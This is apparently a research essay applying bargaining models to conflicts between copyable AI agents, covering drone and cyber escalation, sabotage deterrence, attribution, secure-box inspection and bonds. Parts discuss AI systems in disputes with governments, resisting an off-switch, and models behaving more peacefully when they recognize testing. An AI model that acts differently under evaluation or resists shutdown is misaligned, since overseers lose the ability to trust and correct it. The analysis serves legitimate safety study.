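Treating the survey percentages as probabilities shows how the effects might combine, although approval in a survey isn't the same as a government's decision. A drone is sent and shot down in 0.52 × 0.72 = 37% of cases, compared with 19% for a crewed aircraft. Escalation follows in about 9% of all cases with drones and 12% with crewed aircraft. So drones double the number of shootdowns but reduce escalation by more than a quarter. This reduction would disappear if governments considered sending drones about 40% more often than crewed aircraft because drones are more convenient.

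The pattern was similar among 656 people whom CNAS recruited as experts. It was weaker among 263 respondents in India, who were much more willing to escalate over a drone and showed no statistically significant difference between drones and crewed aircraft. CNAS suggests that they may be used to escalation because of the long conflict over Kashmir.

Military professionals show the same restraint over drones in more realistic settings. In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) divided 28 people with military experience into seven teams of planners. In the scenario, a fictional country had shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft, and each team had half an hour to plan a response. Four teams had lost a drone, while the other three had lost a similar aircraft and its crew of four.

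None of the teams that lost a drone recommended a military strike, and all three teams that lost a crew did. If the type of aircraft had made no difference, there would have been a 1 in 35 chance that the three teams recommending strikes were exactly the three that lost a crew. Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 American officers, who on average favored a milder response to losing a drone than to losing a crewed aircraft, even when the crewed aircraft's pilot had been rescued.

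The discussions help explain why. Teams that lost a drone joked about it, and one officer said, "We are not going to war over a Predator." But these teams also worried that ignoring the attack would invite more, so they proposed diplomatic protests, fighter escorts and shows of force. Teams that lost a crew were angrier and more willing to take risks.

Governments have behaved similarly. In October 2015, Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia did not visibly respond. A month later, Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. When Iran destroyed an American drone worth $130 million in 2019, President Trump stressed that nobody had been on board, and the United States answered with a cyberattack.

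MIT SHASS's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare* summarizes Lin-Greenberg's later book, *The Remote Revolution*. About 100 countries now have access to military drones. Lin-Greenberg finds that leaders use force in more situations because of drones, though the resulting confrontations often don't escalate. He doesn't think drones prevent war, and warns that leaders who see little downside to using force may get into more confrontations.

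Destroying an AI agent that has a backup might provoke as little anger as destroying a drone, or less. But the planners in the war games also held back because their next step, such as a missile strike, might have killed people and started a war. If two software agents would lose as little by taking each further step as by taking the first, nothing comparable would stop them from escalating.

### Do cyberattacks escalate?

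Most studies find that people are reluctant to escalate with cyberattacks or in response to them. The Monkey Cage's *Frankly, the United States is under attack* (2018) describes a survey experiment in which 800 people chose how to respond in a crisis. About 52% chose to de-escalate, 30% chose a minor diplomatic or economic escalation, and 18% chose to escalate with offensive action. In war games on the same theme, players representing China tended to wait and gather intelligence.

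Jensen and Valeriano (2019), in *What do we know about cyber escalation*, went further and called cyber operations "a valuable escalatory offramp", a way to respond to an attack without using military force. The Institute for Defense Analyses, an American research organization, objected that the studies behind this claim weren't designed to test it. People who chose mild cyber responses might not have chosen harsher ones if cyberattacks had been impossible. A test has to give some players cyber options and withhold them from others in the same crisis. Jensen, Valeriano and Whitt (2024), in *How cyber operations can reduce escalation pressures*, have since reported evidence for the claim from an experimental war game.

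Real wars also provide some support. In *Invisible Digital Front* (2017), Nadiya Kostyuk and Yuri Zhukov compared cyberattacks with fighting on the ground and found no discernible pattern of either occurring in response to the other. Even the two sides' hackers didn't seem to respond to each other. Small Wars Journal similarly found that cyberattacks in recent conflicts had not led to escalation. RUSI, a British defense think tank, sees a low risk that cyberattacks will lead to armed conflict, but RUSI adds that an adversary may see an attack as more serious than the attacker does.

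There are at least two reasons not to rely heavily on this record. A government may choose a cyberattack because it already wants to avoid war. Its restraint would then explain both the choice of weapon and the mild outcome. Past attacks also achieved little, which gave victims little reason to retaliate. Kostyuk and Zhukov think the separation between cyberattacks and battlefield operations may be temporary, since many armies still struggle to coordinate aircraft with ground troops a century after the First World War. More effective cyberattacks could provoke stronger reactions.

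Escalation is also hard to measure. *Operationalizing cyber conflict escalation*, published in August 2026, observes that researchers often measure it by the number or severity of incidents. An increase in small hacks might then look like escalation even if no dispute had become more intense.

### Are cheap threats believable?

According to the usual theory of threats, a state shows that it is serious by doing something costly that a bluffing state wouldn't do, such as moving troops to a border. A threat to use cheap weapons should therefore be unconvincing.

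The political scientist Amy Zegart disagrees in *Cheap fights, credible threats*, which draws on a survey of 259 foreign military officers. She finds that costly signals are less convincing than theorists assumed. In a long conflict, the question is often whether a state will keep fighting, and a state that risks few lives can fight for longer.

The bargaining model supports part of this. If A's costs are low, A would fight over a slightly unfavorable share, so B should believe A's threat to do so. This could prevent fights that begin because B mistakes a serious threat for a bluff, but it wouldn't correct B's mistakes about A's strength.

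Zegart's argument also applies most clearly to one-sided conflicts. In Stanford FSI's *Armed drones changing conflict faster than anticipated, Stanford scholar finds*, Zegart describes a state with armed drones threatening one without them, at "vanishingly low costs" to itself but high costs to its target. This matches the first situation in the table at the start of this section, where the range is wide and the target has good reason to give way. Zegart expects targets to develop countermeasures. If these work, or if targets acquire similar weapons that do little damage, the range could narrow again.

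### How AI changes the cost of hacking

Some AI systems are now so good at finding software flaws that their developers restrict access to them. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026) reports that Anthropic cited cyber risk when it first limited its Mythos models to a few selected organizations. In June 2026, Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public with new safeguards.

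The same skill helps attackers find flaws and helps defenders find and fix them. Whether attacks become easier therefore depends on which side improves faster. If a system has 20 serious flaws, any of which would let an attacker in, the attacker needs to find only one that the defender has not yet fixed.

| Chance that the attacker finds each flaw | Chance that the defender has fixed it | Chance of a break-in |
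|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 40% |
| 50% | 80% | 88% |
| 50% | 95% | 40% |
| 50% | 99% | 10% |

The numbers are invented, and the calculation is for independent flaws. An attacker that becomes ten times better at finding flaws gains nothing if the defender leaves only a tenth as many open. But a defender that finds a flaw still has to fix it, and hospitals and power companies may take months to install a repair that an AI system wrote in minutes. Attackers can exploit the flaw in the meantime.

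AI could also help victims recover faster. Unlike better security, which stops attacks from succeeding, faster recovery makes successful attacks less harmful and so narrows the range of deals that both sides prefer to fighting, as backups do. If two agents could break into each other's systems but could also repair their own within minutes, they would have very little to lose by fighting.

The two sides might also find it hard to judge each other's strength. A government can test a missile in public, but a hacker who demonstrates an attack shows the victim what to fix. The War on the Rocks article notes that cyber capabilities often lose their value once revealed, so both sides have reason to hide them. Cheap hacking can therefore combine low costs with high uncertainty about strength, which is when the bargaining model predicts the most fighting.

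### Could the threat of sabotage prevent a race?

Easy sabotage might also discourage states from trying to dominate others with AI. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, and compare it to the nuclear standoff of the Cold War. If one country seemed close to building AI powerful enough to dominate the others, its rivals could sabotage the project. Since each country would expect this, none would gain by racing ahead. Hendrycks and colleagues say they are describing a situation that may soon exist, not recommending attacks on AI facilities.

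MAIM is hassling on a large scale. States would start with covert sabotage or cyberattacks and bomb data centers only as a last resort. In Schram's model, sabotage could avert a preventive war because it is far less destructive than war between great powers.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) also argues that racing is a mistake, but warns that this kind of deterrence could weaken if AI makes projects much better at detecting spies and resisting cyberattacks. Deterrence would then rest on threats to launch missiles, which would be dangerously unstable.

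Schram's condition for war shows how this could happen. With combined war costs of 0.5 and a hassling skill of 0.5, B goes to war only if A's chance of winning would grow by more than 0.625. If A's defenses improve until B can't hassle it at all, that threshold falls to 0.5. A project that would raise A's chance of winning by 0.6 would then lead to war instead of sabotage. A could avoid war by slowing down, if it realized how little sabotage B could still do and could stop its project in time.

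The threat of sabotage could also fail to deter a country even if sabotage works. A country that expected nothing worse than a cyberattack might build faster, as A does in Schram's first example. Backups would also weaken the threat, because a project that kept copies of its code and model weights offline could restore them after a cyberattack and lose only days or weeks. To cause a longer delay, a rival would have to destroy chips or power supplies, probably by bombing them.

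### Attacks that nobody admits to

Deterrence requires the victim to know whom to punish. Suppose an attack would gain the attacker 0.05, and punishment would cost it 0.2. If the victim always identified the attacker, the threat of punishment would easily be enough. But the victim may miss the attacker or blame somebody innocent, and a state that expects punishment either way has little reason to behave. The threat works only if

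(chance of punishment if guilty − chance of punishment if innocent) × 0.2 > 0.05.

| | Punished if guilty | Punished if innocent | Expected extra cost of attacking | Is the attack deterred? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good evidence | 60% | 10% | 0.10 | Yes |
| Poor evidence | 40% | 20% | 0.04 | No |
| Poor evidence, and the victim retaliates on any suspicion | 90% | 80% | 0.02 | No |

A victim with poor evidence can't make up for it by retaliating more readily. In this example, doing so weakens deterrence and leads to more fights with innocent parties. Raising the punishment to 0.3 would deter the attack even with poor evidence, but each mistaken retaliation would do more harm.

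Attackers can also deny involvement when everybody knows who they are. *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone* (Sukin and Hedgecock, 2026) gives the unmarked soldiers in Ukraine as one example, since their origin was hardly in doubt. A government that traces a cyberattack may be unable to prove its case in public without revealing how it detects intruders or which flaws it has yet to fix.

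Sukin and Hedgecock used survey experiments with cadets at the US Military Academy to test how deniability affects retaliation. The cadets were more likely to want to escalate when an attack came through cyberspace or a proxy group, but they preferred less intense forms of escalation. They may have favored escalation because small, proportionate reprisals do little to deter an opponent who can attack cheaply through somebody else. Cheap, deniable attacks might therefore lead to more frequent but milder retaliation.

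Copying could make attackers even harder to identify. If somebody stole a copy of an agent and used it in an attack, the attack might look exactly like the original's work. A thief could therefore frame the agent's owner, and an owner that did order an attack could claim that the agent had been stolen.

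## Could copyable agents misjudge each other less?

Low costs of fighting are most dangerous when each side is unsure how strong the other is. Copying might reduce this uncertainty as well as the costs, because an agent, unlike an army, can give its rival a copy of itself to examine. If the uncertainty fell as fast as the costs, the risk of a fight would not rise.

### How precise would the estimates have to be?

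A take-it-or-leave-it demand is sure to avoid fighting only if W is at least 2ε. If W falls tenfold, from 0.4 to 0.04, A's uncertainty about its chance of winning (ε) must therefore fall from 20 percentage points in either direction to two for the demand to remain sure to avoid fighting. If ε fell only from 0.2 to 0.05, the chance of fighting at W = 0.04 would still be 60%, down from 90%.

ε measures only what B knows and A doesn't, so A doesn't have to predict who would win. If the outcome of a fight would depend on something neither side can foresee, both can treat the odds as even and divide the prize accordingly. Inspection only has to show A what B knows, which is easier than forecasting a war. But copying may also add to what B knows. B could stage thousands of mock attacks on copies of its own systems and learn its strength far more exactly than a state can. If B kept the results secret,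 ε would grow.

Agents built on the same model might agree for a simpler reason, which is that they make the same mistakes. An error that both sides share doesn't prevent a deal, however large the error is. In the earlier example where each side's estimate had a standard deviation of 0.05, independent errors left no acceptable deal 29% of the time at W = 0.04. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, this falls to about 4%.

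### Letting copies inspect each other

Clifton suggests that agents could copy themselves, let the copies examine each other, and pass back only the facts they need for a deal. A version of this appears in DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, and works roughly as follows:

1. Each agent puts a copy of itself in a secure box, a computing environment from which the copies can't act on the outside world.
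2. The copies read each other's complete code, including the conditions under which each agent has bound itself to disclose a fact or accept a deal.
3. The copies report to the original agents what those conditions imply, meaning which facts to disclose and what each agent will do.
4. If a copy tries to send out anything that the other agent has refused to disclose, the box deletes its contents.

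The copies negotiate directly and the box only keeps their secrets from leaking, so the agents don't need a mediator. Human negotiators can't do the same, because if the talks fail, nobody can make an inspector forget what they saw.

### Why proof of strength can expose a weakness

The box might be unnecessary if B had only its strength to hide. Fearon's point about bluffing was that A learns nothing from a claim that any B could make, but only a strong B can prove its strength. The strongest agents would therefore show their proof, then the strongest of those left, and so on, until A could infer that any agent that stayed silent was weak. Economists call this unraveling. It can fail when producing proof takes a lot of resources, or when A can't tell whether B is hiding something or simply can't prove its strength.

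It can also fail when the proof reveals something else. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2022) show how in *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, using an example adapted from Slantchev and Tarar. With illustrative numbers, suppose A would win a fight 40% of the time against a strong B and 60% of the time against a weak B, and thinks the two are equally likely. Fighting costs each side 2% of the prize's value. A does best to demand 62% of the prize, which a weak B accepts and a strong B rejects, so they fight half the time.

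B also has a weak point in one of two places. B would lose 0.1 in a surprise attack on the right place, but A would lose more than it could hope to gain by attacking the wrong one, so A won't guess. But anyone who inspects B closely enough to measure its strength will also find the weak point. If a strong B allows the inspection, A lowers its demand to 0.42, leaving B with 0.58, and then attacks the weak point, which reduces B's share to 0.48. B would rather keep its secret and fight, because a fight is worth 0.58 to it.

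B can solve this by disclosing everything, but only after A commits to not exploiting the weak point and to taking 0.41 if B turns out to be strong and 0.61 if B turns out to be weak. Both sides then do slightly better. A gets 0.51 on average instead of 0.50, a strong B gets 0.59 instead of 0.58, and a weak B gets 0.39 instead of 0.38.

If B could prove its strength without revealing its weak point, it wouldn't need A's promise, but this may be difficult for an AI agent. DiGiovanni and Clifton point out that a neural network may have no cleanly separate parts, so an agent that shares its weights to prove its skill may also reveal its flaws. Handing a copy to a rival would be as risky as having one captured.

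### What conditional disclosure requires

DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that agents with the right abilities can always reach an outcome that wastes nothing, whatever they are hiding from each other. Each agent submits a device, a rule that can read the other agent's rule. The device discloses its agent's secrets and carries out the deal if the other device is the expected one. Otherwise, it punishes the other agent and discloses nothing to it, so neither agent can gain by submitting a different device.

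This does not contradict Fey and Ramsay's impossibility result for uncertain strength, because in their model each side can lie about its strength and attack at any time. DiGiovanni and Clifton assume that neither side can fake a disclosure or break a commitment. They also assume that both sides start with the same beliefs about how likely each level of strength is, and that both trust a shared source of random numbers.

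They also design programs that could serve as these devices. Two such programs may each wait to see what the other would do and never finish. To prevent this, each program cooperates unconditionally with some small probability. This solution extends earlier work by Caspar Oesterheld. If the probability is 1%, an agent can gain at most about 2% of the largest possible payoff by cheating. But two agents with fighting costs of 0.02 each save only 2% of the prize by not fighting, so they would need to set the probability lower.

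DiGiovanni and Clifton called their result an idealized standard and wrote that neither human institutions nor AI systems had the transparency it requires. An agent's commitments may be implicit in its weights, and agents trained separately by different developers might not be able to read each other's commitments.

### How accurate does an inspection have to be?

AI models can already read simple strategies. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models the source code of 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player is tempted to betray a cooperative partner. The models had to predict whether a program would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time, and 84% after the researchers replaced every name in the code with a random string.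 Models did worse on programs that made random choices.

Leaving the weak point aside, an inspection that identified B correctly 88% of the time would be very useful in the example of the strong and weak B. When the result is "strong", A is 88% sure that B is strong and makes the safe demand of 0.42. A and B fight only when the inspection mistakes a strong B for a weak one, which happens 6% of the time.

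If the inspection were right only 80% of the time, A would ignore the result, because at these costs it risks the larger demand unless it is at least 83% sure that B is strong. They would still fight half the time. If fighting cost each side 0.05 instead of 0.02, A would make the smaller demand once it was 67% sure, and the same inspection would cut the chance of a fight from 50% to 10%. Agents with low costs of fighting therefore need more accurate inspections than others do.

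Copyable agents also have less reason to pay for inspections. In the example, fights happen half the time and each wastes 4% of the prize, so a perfect inspection saves 2% of the prize on average. In a dispute over $100,000 of computing time, that makes an inspection worth at most $2,000.

### Would agents trust the box?

Existing hardware called trusted execution environments comes close to the secure box. It is designed to keep a program's data secret even from the machine's owner. In *NDAI Agreements*, Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025) propose using it to sell inventions. An inventor's AI agent shows the invention to a buyer's agent inside the hardware, which deletes everything if the agents don't agree on a price.

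Such hardware isn't perfectly secure, so Stephenson and colleagues suggest dividing the secret among several providers. The secret is safe only up to a certain value, which depends on how many providers would have to collude to steal it, how likely each is to get caught, and how large the penalty is. By their formula, if each breach has a 50% chance of being detected, one provider can protect a secret worth as much as the penalty, and a secret that takes three providers to steal can be worth 21 times the penalty. A flaw that would disable every copy of a widely used agent could be worth more than any penalty a provider could pay.

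The agents must also believe that the box is secure. Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, tested this with ten models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model acted for an inventor and answered a buyer's questions. Another model then scored how much each one revealed, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything).

| What the inventor's agent knew | Average disclosure |
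|---|---|
| It was not in a secure box | 0.30 |
| The prompt described a secure box | 0.45 |
| The prompt described a secure box, and a security check passed | 0.47 |
| The prompt described a secure box, and a security check failed | 0.09 |

All ten models disclosed less after a failed check, as they should. A passed check had mixed effects. Compared with the prompt alone, Claude Sonnet 4.6 disclosed more than twice as much, GPT-5.2 hardly changed, and GPT-4o disclosed 71% less. An unsupported sentence in the prompt also raised disclosure by almost half, so the models were somewhat gullible. The boxes and checks were simulated, but the models had no way to detect this.

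In an earlier experiment, language models played the board game Diplomacy, and in some games they had a secure channel for negotiating secret pacts. Bottazzi and Park had expected the channel to produce more alliances, but the models formed fewer and weaker ones. Bottazzi and Park suspect that the models didn't recognize that the channel was safe.

### What an inspection might miss

Even a willing agent may be hard to measure. Goldstein gives several reasons why AI capabilities are harder to judge than those of an ordinary military rival. A benchmark score doesn't translate into a chance of winning a conflict. Nobody has fought a war against AI systems, so there is no record to learn from. Much of the fighting might also be over data and networks. Developers can't read a system's plans from its weights, and systems that behave predictably in tests can do surprising things in new settings.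 AI systems may also act too fast for people to anticipate the effect on a battle.

Goldstein accepts that this wouldn't matter much if both sides found the odds equally hard to estimate and reached the same answer. But humans and AI systems may analyze the same data differently. People may also be overconfident, because many doubt that AI systems could ever be real agents. In the extreme case, leaders who see AI systems as tools would put their own chance of winning at 100%. If the AI system put its own chance at 50%, the two sides could reach a deal only if their combined costs of fighting were at least half the prize. Goldstein's suggestions include better measurement, war games that involve AI systems, and designing those systems to analyze data the way people do. Two copyable agents would avoid the differences between human and machine reasoning, but they would still lack past wars from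 which to estimate the odds.

A rival could also cheat by handing over fake code or changing its code after sharing it, as Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) note in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*. They add that simulating an agent is informative only if the agent can't distinguish the simulation from reality. Current models often recognize when someone is testing them, so a copy might act more peacefully in a simulation than the original would in a real dispute.

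Clifton gives three reasons why even very capable agents might not solve these problems. First, designing a more transparent successor could be slow, and an agent that stopped to do it might fall behind its rivals. Second, AI systems may become able to start destructive conflicts before they can examine each other. Third, the only way to learn how willing a very complex agent is to fight may be to simulate what it would do in many situations, which would take a lot of computing power.

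### Demands that clash

Two agents that know the odds and costs of fighting exactly can still fight if each has already bound itself to a demand that the other can't accept. DiGiovanni's 2026 model isolates this problem by assuming that the agents have no private information and that their commitments are fully credible.

The model has two phases. In the first, two agents, Alice and Bob, each choose a program to bargain for them. They can do this in stages, such as by first ruling out any program that would accept less than half. The second phase begins once each knows which program the other has chosen. If Alice's program demands 50% and Bob's demands 70%, the total is 120%. Neither side can back down, so bargaining fails and the agents may fight.

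A sensible agent might take this risk if it has to commit before it knows what the other will do. Suppose each agent is equally likely to win a fight, and a fight costs each of them 0.02. Each can either insist on 51% or stay flexible and accept as little as 49%, and two flexible agents split the prize equally. If Bob is flexible, insisting gains Alice 0.01. If Bob insists too, they fight, and Alice gets 0.48 instead of the 0.49 she would have got by being flexible. Insisting is worthwhile if Alice thinks Bob is more than 50% likely to be flexible. If a fight cost each of them 0.2, she would need to be more than 95% sure that he is flexible.

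But with higher costs, they could also make bigger demands. If each agent chooses between insisting on 60% and accepting 40%, and a fight costs each of them 0.2, the threshold is 50% again. Low costs make clashes more likely when the size of the disagreement stays the same, as it might if the agents have different ideas of what is fair.

Seeing the other side's commitments can be a disadvantage. Bob gains by committing early only if Alice will find out and adjust. DiGiovanni suggests Alice might therefore refuse to look until her own commitment is ready, although this is risky because Bob might do the same. In one of Kovařík and colleagues' examples, a player who can't foresee the opponent's move earns 2. If the player can foresee it, the opponent may switch to a move against which the player can earn at most 1.

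Agents could make their commitments conditional. One of DiGiovanni's examples is a program that demands everything if it can prove that the other program would give in, and otherwise accepts no less than half. Clifton proposes layered commitments, in which agents whose demands clash move to a second round of bargaining that they agreed on in advance. But Clifton warns that making commitments somewhat more credible, but not perfectly so, could lead to more conflict by encouraging agents to make threats.

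Agents that can't coordinate in advance may look for an obvious stopping point, which the economist Thomas Schelling called a focal point. For two similar agents, an equal split is one. Goldstein argues that AI systems and humans would have fewer focal points, because the limits people observe in war often depend on both sides having something similar to protect, such as cities and civilians. In Goldstein's example, a war that both sides limit is worth 0.4 to each, and an all-out war is worth 0.1 to each. If only one side holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Each side should hold back only if it thinks the other is at least 50% likely to do so, and without a shared sense of where to stop, both may find it hard to be that confident.

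### When only one side can be copied

In a dispute between an AI system and a government or company, only the AI system can provide a copy of itself. Kovařík and colleagues study this one-sided case with an investor, Alice, who could let a company's AI manage $100,000. If the AI is honest, it earns another $50,000, which Alice and the company share. If it isn't, the company takes the whole $150,000. Alice expects to be cheated, so she keeps her money in the bank.

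Now suppose Alice can pay $7,000 to simulate the AI before deciding. Walking away is still an equilibrium, but there is another in which she usually runs the simulation and the company cheats only 7% of the time. Alice then gains $16,250 on average and the company gains $25,000. Kovařík and colleagues prove that cheap simulation can help both sides whenever the only obstacle is a lack of trust in the side that can be simulated.

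In other cases, simulation helps only one side, or neither. When one player's gain is always the other's loss, only the player who runs the simulation can benefit. Simulation can also destroy cooperation that depends on privacy. If one business partner could learn the other's password by simulating them choosing it, and then steal the profits, the other would never agree to the partnership. B's weak point creates the same problem.

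The bargaining model also gives a mixed result. In one example, an institution makes a take-it-or-leave-it demand to an AI system that knows the odds. Fighting reduces the institution's payoff by 0.2 and the AI system's by 0.02. The institution estimates its chance of winning at 50%, give or take 20 percentage points.

| | Chance of fighting | Institution's average payoff | AI system's average payoff |
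|---|---|---|---|
| No inspection | 45% | 0.36 | 0.54 |
| The institution learns the exact odds first | 0% | 0.52 | 0.48 |

Inspection prevents every fight, but the institution gains more than the total benefit of avoiding them. AI systems weak enough to have accepted the original demand lose out, because they can no longer profit from the institution's ignorance of their strength. A strong AI system does equally well with or without inspection, so a small payment would persuade it to volunteer, and any system that refused would then look weak.

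The AI system learns nothing about the institution by being inspected. If the AI system makes the demands, and the institution has secret weapons or hidden allies, the inspection doesn't change the risk of a fight. An AI system might also be able to prove that it would keep a deal, but a government can't prove that its next leader would. Goldstein mentions that humans might ask for an off-switch. An AI system that accepted one would give up much of its power to resist later, so the deal would depend on the humans' promise, which nobody can verify by inspection.

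## Are frequent cheap fights worse than rare costly ones, and what would make settlement more attractive?

If agents fight more often only because each fight does less damage, they may be no worse off. One can check by multiplying the chance of a fight by what it wastes. In the example where only B knows the odds and A makes a take-it-or-leave-it demand, a fight wastes the two sides' combined costs, W, so their average loss per dispute is

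W × (1 − W/(2ε)).

The fighters' own loss is zero when W is at least 2ε, because nobody fights, and close to zero when W is close to zero. It is largest at the intermediate cost W = ε, where half of all disputes end in a fight.

Other people may be harmed too. Let h be the harm that each fight does to bystanders, as a fraction of the prize. The total average loss is then

(W + h) × (1 − W/(2ε)).

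With ε = 0.1 and h = 0.2, this gives:

| Width W | Chance of fighting | Fighters' average loss | Bystanders' average loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 50% | 0.050 | 0.100 | 0.150 |
| 0.04 | 80% | 0.032 | 0.160 | 0.192 |
| 0.01 | 95% | 0.010 | 0.190 | 0.200 |

When h is at least 2ε, as it is here, any drop in the fighters' costs that leads to more fights also raises the total loss. If h is smaller, the total loss rises until W drops to ε − h/2, then falls as W drops further.

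Whether h stays the same depends on why the fighters now lose less by fighting. More precise weapons might reduce the damage to everyone, but a backup protects only the agent that has it. If two agents fight by disabling a data center that a hospital also uses, both can restore themselves from backups within minutes, but the hospital still loses its systems.

Cheap fights look better by comparison when the agents are unsure only about each other's costs. In the earlier example where all costs fell by a factor of ten, the chance of fighting stayed at 25%. The fighters' average loss fell from about 0.06 to 0.006, and with h = 0.2 the bystanders' loss stayed at 0.05, so the total loss roughly halved.

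### Fights that grow, recur or encourage arming

These calculations leave out escalation. Suppose a cheap fight has a 1% chance of escalating into one that does damage worth 20 times the prize. The expected damage from escalation is then 0.2 times the prize. If the fighters would suffer that damage and know it, W rises from 0.04 to 0.24 and they don't fight. If bystanders would suffer it instead, the fighters have no reason to hold back, and the third row of the table applies.

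These calculations also assume a single dispute that one fight settles. The fighters lose 0.05 per dispute at W = 0.1 and 0.032 at W = 0.04, so they lose more overall at the lower W if they have more than about 1.6 times as many disputes. Software that runs much faster than people could easily have that many. A loser that can restore itself might also reopen the same dispute. If every fight had a 90% chance of leading to another, there would be ten fights on average, and at 0.04 each they would waste 0.4 in total. Agents that foresaw this would have a strong reason to settle if they trusted the settlement to last. Each fight also reveals something about both sides' strength, so later fights should become less likely unless the agents change quickly.

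Less destructive wars can also encourage arming. In *Third Party Intervention and Strategic Militarization*, Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues (2019) analyze a dispute in which a challenger secretly decides whether to arm, and the other side then makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer. An unarmed challenger accepts any offer, so war happens when an armed challenger gets a low one.

To see what their formulas imply, suppose arming costs 0.06 and raises the challenger's chance of winning a war from one in six to two in five.

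| | Destructive wars | Less destructive wars |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the prize that war destroys if the challenger is armed | 50% | 10% |
| Share that war would destroy if the challenger were unarmed | 40% | 4% |
| Chance that the challenger arms | 17% | 67% |
| Chance of war | 10% | 20% |
| Average spending on arms | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Average loss from war | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Total waste | 0.06 | 0.06 |

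Making war less destructive saves the two sides nothing in total, because the challenger then arms more often. Meirowitz and colleagues prove that the total waste equals the cost of arming, as long as that cost is low enough to tempt the challenger to arm. The challenger gets better terms, at the other side's expense.

Making arms more expensive can also make war more likely. In the right-hand column, doubling the cost of arming to 0.12 would double the chance of war to 40%, because the other side would make low offers more often. Only a cost above 0.2 would stop the challenger from arming and so prevent war. For AI agents, arming might mean secretly buying more computing power, and a modest tax on computing power could raise the chance of war in the same way.

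There is even a case for allowing wars that waste little. Fey and Ramsay consider a dispute in which each side knows only what a war would be worth to itself, and every combination of values in which war would waste some of the prize is equally likely. No procedure can always prevent war under these conditions, and the best one settles only the disputes in which war would waste the most. If both sides expect the same payoff from war, it settles the dispute only when war would waste more than about 42% of the prize. A mediator following this rule would allow most fights between evenly matched agents with low conflict costs. But the rule counts only the fighters' losses, so a mediator who also cared about bystanders should be less willing to allow a fight.

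### Making fights more expensive can backfire

Making fights more destructive would make them less frequent, but each one would do more harm. If W rises from 0.04 to 0.1, the chance of a fight falls from 80% to 50%, but the fighters' average loss per dispute rises from 0.032 to 0.05. That loss falls below 0.032 only if W rises above 0.16. Accidental fights would reduce the benefit further, because making fights more destructive wouldn't prevent them. If 16% of disputes led to a fight by accident, the average loss at W = 0.2 would again be 0.032.

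A penalty that transfers money avoids part of this problem. Suppose the rise in W from 0.04 to 0.1 comes from fines paid to someone else. Each fight still destroys only 0.04, so the average waste falls to 0.02. Deposits, subsidies and trade can also give agents more to lose without making fights more destructive.

### Deposits that both sides lose if they fight

Each agent could deposit a bond of b with an outsider and lose it if the two fight. This adds b to each side's cost of fighting, so it widens the bargaining range, W, by 2b. At W = 0.04 and ε = 0.1, a bond of 0.08 each raises W to 0.2, which is enough to make A's take-it-or-leave-it demand safe. If a mediator proposes a fixed split instead, 0.03 each is enough. In a dispute over $100,000 of computing time, these bonds would be $8,000 and $3,000 per agent.

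Whoever holds the bonds must be able to keep them from both agents. A court or an escrow company could hold them for two businesses. If the winner of a fight could seize both bonds, the bonds would become part of the prize. The range of deals would stay 0.04 wide, and the same error about the odds would matter more because the prize would be larger. The holder also shouldn't keep the money after a fight, since it would then profit from provoking one.

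It matters a great deal whether both sides post a bond:

| Who posts a bond | Chance of fighting | A's average payoff | B's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 80% | 0.484 | 0.484 |
| Each posts 0.08 | 0% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Only A posts 0.16 | 0% | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| Only B posts 0.16 | 0% | 0.58 | 0.42 |

A bond from one side prevents as many fights as bonds from both, but it also shifts the terms against the side that posts it, so an agent that posted one alone would do worse than if it had risked a fight. When A is unsure how strong B is, a known increase in either side's costs changes both the terms of a settlement and the chance of war. Meirowitz and colleagues discuss a related objection by the political scientist Rupen Cetinyan, who argued that outside intervention should mainly change the terms. That is right when both sides know the odds and costs, because they would have settled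 anyway.

The agents should agree on bonds before they know who would be stronger in a particular dispute, much as unions and employers can agree on negotiating rules in advance. With equal bonds, B gets half the prize however strong it is, but a strong B could expect more than that from a fight. In this example, B would refuse to post a bond whenever it knew that p was below 0.48, which happens 40% of the time.

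If both agents lose their bonds whenever they fight, the holder doesn't have to find out who started it. But it does have to recognize that a fight has taken place, and that the two agents were the ones fighting. A third party could attack one of them and make the attack look like the other's work. With unreliable evidence, the bond must be larger, and the agents will sometimes lose it without having fought:

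| Evidence | Chance of losing the bond after a fight | Chance of losing it without a fight | Bond each side needs | Average loss to both from mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 0.08 | 0 |
| Good | 60% | 10% | 0.16 | 0.032 |
| Poor | 40% | 20% | 0.40 | 0.160 |

Without bonds, the two agents would lose 0.032 on average by fighting. So with good evidence they only break even by posting bonds, and with poor evidence they lose five times as much through the bonds as they would in the fights the bonds prevent. Bystanders might still want the agents to post bonds. An agent might also attack through a copy that had posted no bond, unless the rules made every copy answerable for the others.

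### Paying agents to settle

An outsider could also offer a payment that the agents receive only if they don't fight. With W = 0.04 and ε = 0.1, A needs 0.48 and the strongest possible B needs 0.58, or 1.06 in total, so a subsidy of 0.06 is enough. In general, Fey and Ramsay show that the subsidy must cover the difference between W and their threshold for guaranteed peace. If both sides have private information about their strength, which raised the threshold to 0.2 in the earlier example, the required subsidy rises to 0.16.

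If the mediator can adjust the split, it doesn't matter which agent receives the subsidy. For example, B could receive a subsidy of 0.06 while A gets 0.48 of the prize, or A could receive the subsidy and get 0.42 of the prize. Either way, A ends up with 0.48 and B with 0.58.

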